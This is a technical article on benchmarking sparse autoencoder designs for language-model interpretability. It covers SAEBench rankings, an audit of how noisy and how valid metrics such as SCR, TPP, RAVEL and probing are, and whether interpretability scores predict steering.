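Rankings of SAE designs on real language models don't depend on how researchers generate synthetic data, but they rely on downstream scores. The broadest comparison of this kind is SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One important difference between its downstream rankings and the sparsity–fidelity frontier is the position of Matryoshka SAEs. However, a 2026 audit by Chanin found that two of the scores behind that result are unreliable.

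### The SAEBench rankings

Karvonen and colleagues trained ReLU, p-anneal, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0s, and the finished SAEs had L0s from about 20 to 1,000. They used the same 500 million tokens in the same order for every SAE, which removes much of the variation that made the original results for each design hard to compare.

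SAEBench has eight scores: loss recovered, absorption, unlearning, and the five downstream scores described in the first section. For unlearning, the researchers find latents that fire often on text about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and set them to negative values whenever they fire. The score depends on how far the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls while its accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%.

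The table shows the main results for SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The frontier row covers L0s below 100, and the other rows mainly cover L0s of 40 to 200.

| Score | Best | Worst | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (loss recovered) | BatchTopK | ReLU | Then TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and p-anneal, in that order |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU | P-anneal ahead of Gated |
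| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU | |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU | |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU | |
| Probing with one latent | Matryoshka, or close to best | | ReLU best at L0s above 200 |
| Automated interpretability | | | Better at low L0 |
| Unlearning | | | ReLU comparable to the others |

ReLU SAEs reconstructed worst and also came last on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, so the newer encoders reconstructed better without doing worse on these measures. Position on the frontier therefore matched feature quality for the weakest design but not for the strongest, since Matryoshka SAEs ranked only fifth on the frontier but led on five of the eight scores. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30% to 40% advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on SCR and absorption.

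Between these extremes, the downstream scores often did little to distinguish TopK, BatchTopK, p-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, as the researchers note on the project's results page. Their order on the frontier was clear only at L0s below 100. Between 100 and 500, most designs reconstructed about equally well, and only p-anneal and ReLU still lagged.

### Where the ranking changes

Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the alternatives, and ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents had the best scores for probing with one latent. That test doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often. This may help SAEs with a high L0, but it would not explain why ReLU SAEs gained more than the other designs.

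The best L0 also depends on the score. Automated interpretability often improved at lower L0s, SCR and probing generally did best at moderate values, and RAVEL and TPP continued to improve above an L0 of 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, but one researcher comparing designs at an L0 of 50 and another comparing them at 500 could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same benchmark.

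The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model, which may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the tests to work. That is plausible for a model this small, but it means that the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench comes from one layer of one model. The advantages were also clearest at 65,000 latents and might shrink or vanish in narrower SAEs.

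An earlier version of the benchmark shows how much a ranking can depend on training. In December 2024, the same researchers reported that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had significantly more absorption than ReLU SAEs, and concluded that pursuing fidelity had led the field to worse designs. When they repeated the comparison with an improved ReLU training method, ReLU had the most absorption of any design. They believe the earlier ReLU SAEs had looked good because many of their latents were dead. This fits the finding that absorption increases with width, since an SAE with many dead latents is effectively narrower. The December comparison was also unfair to JumpReLU, because the JumpReLU SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had trained for much longer, and absorption increases with training time.

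### How much the scores vary between runs

Chanin audited six SAEBench scores. One was a newer probing test, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original five and sets the classifier's regularisation strength by cross-validation. He did not audit absorption, which he regards as a test for one specific fault, or unlearning, which needs chat models.

He first measured how much each score changes when nothing about the SAE changes. He ran every test five times with different random seeds on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If $s$ is the standard deviation across those runs, the difference between two SAEs that a researcher has each tested once is reliable only if it exceeds about

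$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ appears because both scores are noisy, and $t_{0.025,4} \approx 2.78$ allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probing, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 113-dataset probing, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
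| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. For SCR, this threshold is large enough to cast doubt on some published improvements. For example, OrtSAE's lead over BatchTopK on Gemma was 0.014, less than half the threshold, though its lead of 0.048 on Llama exceeds it. These thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs, since the standard deviation varied by up to about a factor of two across the four SAEs that Chanin tested.

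A result can vary little between runs and still not generalise beyond the datasets tested. Chanin repeated the tests on a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. On the original five datasets, its best single latents had an accuracy of 0.756, compared with 0.722 for the wider SAE. Both figures are averages over five runs, so the gap is probably real for those datasets. On the 113 datasets, both SAEs scored 0.763. Someone using only the original five would have concluded that the extra width made it harder to find a concept in a single latent.

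### Scores that fall during training

A good metric should generally improve as an SAE trains. To test whether existing metrics do, Chanin trained a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at L0 values of 50 and 100 on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens, and evaluated all four SAEs at 28 points during training. Probing, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score all rose. SCR and TPP fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents. TPP also fell for all four SAEs with 50 or 100 latents removed, although it rose with 10.

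Even with only 10 latents removed, SCR fell with each billion tokens of training by 0.065 for the BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 50 and by 0.033 for the one with an L0 of 100. For the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, it rose by 0.005. At these rates, the Matryoshka SAE's lead over BatchTopK at an L0 of 50 would grow by 0.07 with every billion tokens, so the size of the lead in a benchmark depends partly on how long the SAEs were trained.

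Chanin takes the decline in SCR during training as a sign that SCR responds to something other than quality, but quality might really decline. Training rewards absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues found to increase with training time, and absorption makes it harder to remove a concept by switching off a few latents. Absorption would also explain why SCR fell for BatchTopK but not for the Matryoshka SAE, which resists absorption. It is a weaker explanation for the tests that remove 500 latents, where the score fell for the Matryoshka SAEs too. The decline alone is therefore not decisive evidence against SCR.

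### Agreement with known features

The stronger evidence against SCR and TPP comes from SynthSAEBench, where researchers know the true features. Chanin built synthetic versions of three tests and ran them on 35 SAEs of five designs, with L0s from 15 to 45. In the probing version, for example, a classifier uses a few latents to predict whether a particular feature, or a combination of two or three features, is active. He then compared the SAEs' ranking on each test with their ranking on matched cosine similarity, which measures how closely their decoder directions match the true features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

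| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracked the quality of the directions reasonably well. Its main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish between fairly good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing agreed less well with F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times.

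TPP with 10 latents had no relation to the quality of the directions, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69. TPP also failed a control in which Chanin applied it to rare features that the SAEs were too narrow to have latents for. A good test should show no relation to quality on these features, but the correlation was 0.42 with 10 latents and 0.75 with 100, higher than on the features that the SAEs could represent. He suggests that TPP responds to mixing between the two kinds of feature.

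SCR with 10 latents looks better, since its correlation of 0.65 is similar to that of probing. But it ranked Chanin's hand-built perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one latent to represent the unwanted concept. Removing 10 then deletes nine others, some of which may matter for the task the classifier is supposed to keep. This could also explain why the correlation turns negative when the test removes hundreds of latents, since better SAEs would lose more useful information.

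On three variants of the synthetic data, the correlation between SCR with 10 latents and the quality of the directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin treats this as further evidence that the score is unreliable. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five points can change a lot by chance, so the low ranking of the perfect SAE is stronger evidence.

He could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way, because they need real text and a real language model. For these, he instead took a trained Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent still fired on the same tokens but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

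| Version of the SAE | Original probing, five latents | 113-dataset probing, five latents | Automated interpretability | SCR, 10 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same L0 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.291 |

These runs used a reduced version of some tests, so the scores are comparable only within the table. Scrambling the decoder did not change the probing or automated interpretability scores, because both tests use only the encoder's activations. A high score on either is therefore not direct evidence that the latents' decoder directions match the language model's features. RAVEL does depend on the decoder. The random SAE reached a probing accuracy of about 0.74, so a score in the 0.70s on these tests can be unimpressive.

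Chanin concludes that researchers should avoid SCR and TPP, and that the 113-dataset probing test is the most reliable of the scores he examined. This recommendation is reasonable, but a researcher who reported only that test would learn nothing about the decoder.

### Which Matryoshka advantages remain

Without SCR and TPP, the five advantages of Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench fall to three: absorption, RAVEL and probing.

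The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs is least certain on probing. Karvonen and colleagues used the original one-latent test, the noisiest version of probing in the audit, and all designs scored within a narrow range. Their paper ranks Matryoshka SAEs first at typical L0s, while the project's results page puts them near the top.

RAVEL is better evidence because its scores varied little between runs and depend on the decoder directions as well as the encoder. But nobody can check it against known features, and SAEBench's version works only on Gemma 2 2B. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it hardly distinguished trained SAEs from partly random ones at layer 19 of that model.

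The largest advantage is on absorption, and the nested loss clearly explains it. Chanin did not audit this score, so we don't know how much it varies between runs or how well it agrees with known features. Noise is unlikely to explain the tenfold difference from BatchTopK that Bussmann and colleagues reported. The larger concern is that the score covers only first letters.

The SCR results are still weak evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR with few latents had some relation to quality on synthetic data. The TPP results add almost no evidence. On Gemma 2 2B, the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is good on hierarchical concepts and moderate on separating the attributes of an entity, but there is little reliable evidence that their latents are generally better.

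### Does interpretability predict steering?

Researchers often choose SAEs with high interpretability scores because they expect them to be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this expectation for steering, in which adding a latent's direction should make the model write about a chosen concept. They trained 90 SAEs, each with 16,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs covered six L0s from about 50 to 820 and five designs (ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK), but not Matryoshka.

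For each SAE, they took 100 latents with written descriptions, steered the model with each one, and had it respond to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0. They measured interpretability with the SAEBench score.

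Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient. Ignoring ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across all 90 SAEs it was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Many latents have little effect when used for steering, so Wang and colleagues also looked for the most effective ones. They amplified each latent and measured the change in the probability of the model's most likely next token. They then steered with groups of latents that caused large changes and kept the best group for each SAE.

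| SAEs compared | All sampled latents | Selected latents |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | −0.19 |
| Gated | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| JumpReLU | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| TopK | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| L0 of about 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| L0 of about 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| L0 of about 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| L0 of about 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| L0 of about 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| L0 of about 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

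Agreement was strongest in the sparsest SAEs and disappeared at high L0. After selection, it was close to zero overall and still clearly positive only for TopK. Selection roughly doubled the steering scores (from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B, for example), though some of that gain probably comes from keeping the best group after seeing how it performed. Even the selected latents scored far below the maximum of 2.

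A positive coefficient for an individual design may only mean that its interpretability and steering scores are both higher on some language models or at some L0s, because each design has 18 SAEs spread over three models and six L0s. Grouping SAEs with the same L0 removes the effect of differences in L0, and the average coefficient in those groups before selection was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Interpretability may therefore be an even weaker guide to steering among SAEs of similar sparsity than the overall coefficient of 0.30 suggests.

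The study didn't compare steering with fidelity, but its results allow a rough comparison of the designs. Averaged over the three models, the steering scores before selection were 0.17 for TopK, 0.16 for BatchTopK and ReLU, 0.13 for JumpReLU and 0.12 for Gated. After selection, BatchTopK, which led the frontier in SAEBench, was clearly first at 0.44. ReLU, which was last on that frontier, was second at 0.35, ahead of JumpReLU, TopK and Gated. The averages hide large differences between models. On Gemma 2 9B, for instance, ReLU beat BatchTopK after selection.

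### SAEs against simpler methods

A ranking of SAE designs doesn't show whether any of them is the best tool for a task. The 113-dataset probing test is based on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), which compared SAEs with ordinary methods. According to Chanin's summary, probes that used a few SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression when training data were scarce, labels contained errors, or the test data differed from the training data. One might expect interpretable latents to help in these conditions, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

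Chanin cites a later update, from 2025, in which Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar results on a safety-related probing task. The team announced in the title that it was making SAE research a lower priority. He also cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that SAEs did worse at steering than both prompting and a simple method that uses the difference between average activations with and without a concept.

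The results are similar for SAEBench's own baselines. SAE latents beat individual dimensions of the residual stream on probing, where a single dimension reached an accuracy of only 0.65. On RAVEL, however, a supervised method that learns directions for each attribute scored 0.87, while the Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's noise test scored 0.71.

Supervised methods have an advantage in these comparisons because they use labels to learn the exact concept in question, whereas an SAE learns its latents without knowing the task, and the labels only help to choose among them. The results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to detect or edit a concept for which labelled examples exist. They are weaker evidence about using SAEs to discover concepts that nobody has thought to label, which none of these scores measures. An SAE architecture that scores better than others on probing or steering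 may still be worse than a simple alternative to SAEs.

### How much the frontier predicts

Chanin's audit also lets readers compare fidelity directly with the other scores, both for very different SAEs and for nearly identical ones.

The group of very different SAEs consisted of the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with L0s of 50 and 100. He ranked these four on 30 measures, including reconstruction and downstream scores, and found an average rank correlation of 0.44 between pairs of measures. This probably overstates how well fidelity predicts downstream scores, because reconstruction measures tend to agree with each other, as do versions of the same test with different numbers of latents. Two of the SAEs had twice the L0 of the others, so some of the agreement may reflect sparsity rather than architecture.

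For the similar group, he trained Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested prefixes the training loss sampled at each step, from one to four. The average correlation between the measures' rankings was 0.08, so the order on one measure gave almost no information about the order on another. Even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of the original probing test disagreed, with a correlation of −0.4 between their rankings.

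Some of this disagreement is noise. Chanin trained each of the four variants with three random seeds and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant rather than the seed or the point in training. Only seven of 34 measures differed reliably between variants. Four of these were reconstruction or related basic measures, and the other three were RAVEL and the 113-dataset probing test with one and with five latents. For SCR with 10 latents and the original probing test with one latent, a different variant scored best with each seed.

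Noise is not the whole explanation, because the mismatch between fidelity and the most reliable downstream score was the same for all three seeds. Fewer prefixes always gave lower squared error, but two prefixes always scored best on the 113-dataset probing test with five latents. The difference in probing may be too small to matter in practice, but a researcher who tuned the design for fidelity would have chosen one prefix and had no sign that two were better on this test.

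The sparsity-fidelity frontier is a moderate guide to feature quality when SAEs differ greatly. It identifies poorly trained SAEs and places ReLU below the newer encoders, as does most of SAEBench. It is misleading for designs such as Matryoshka, which gives up some fidelity to prevent a specific fault. Among variants of the same design, fidelity rankings are precise and repeatable but give almost no information about which SAE has better latents, and most current downstream scores are too noisy to show this either.
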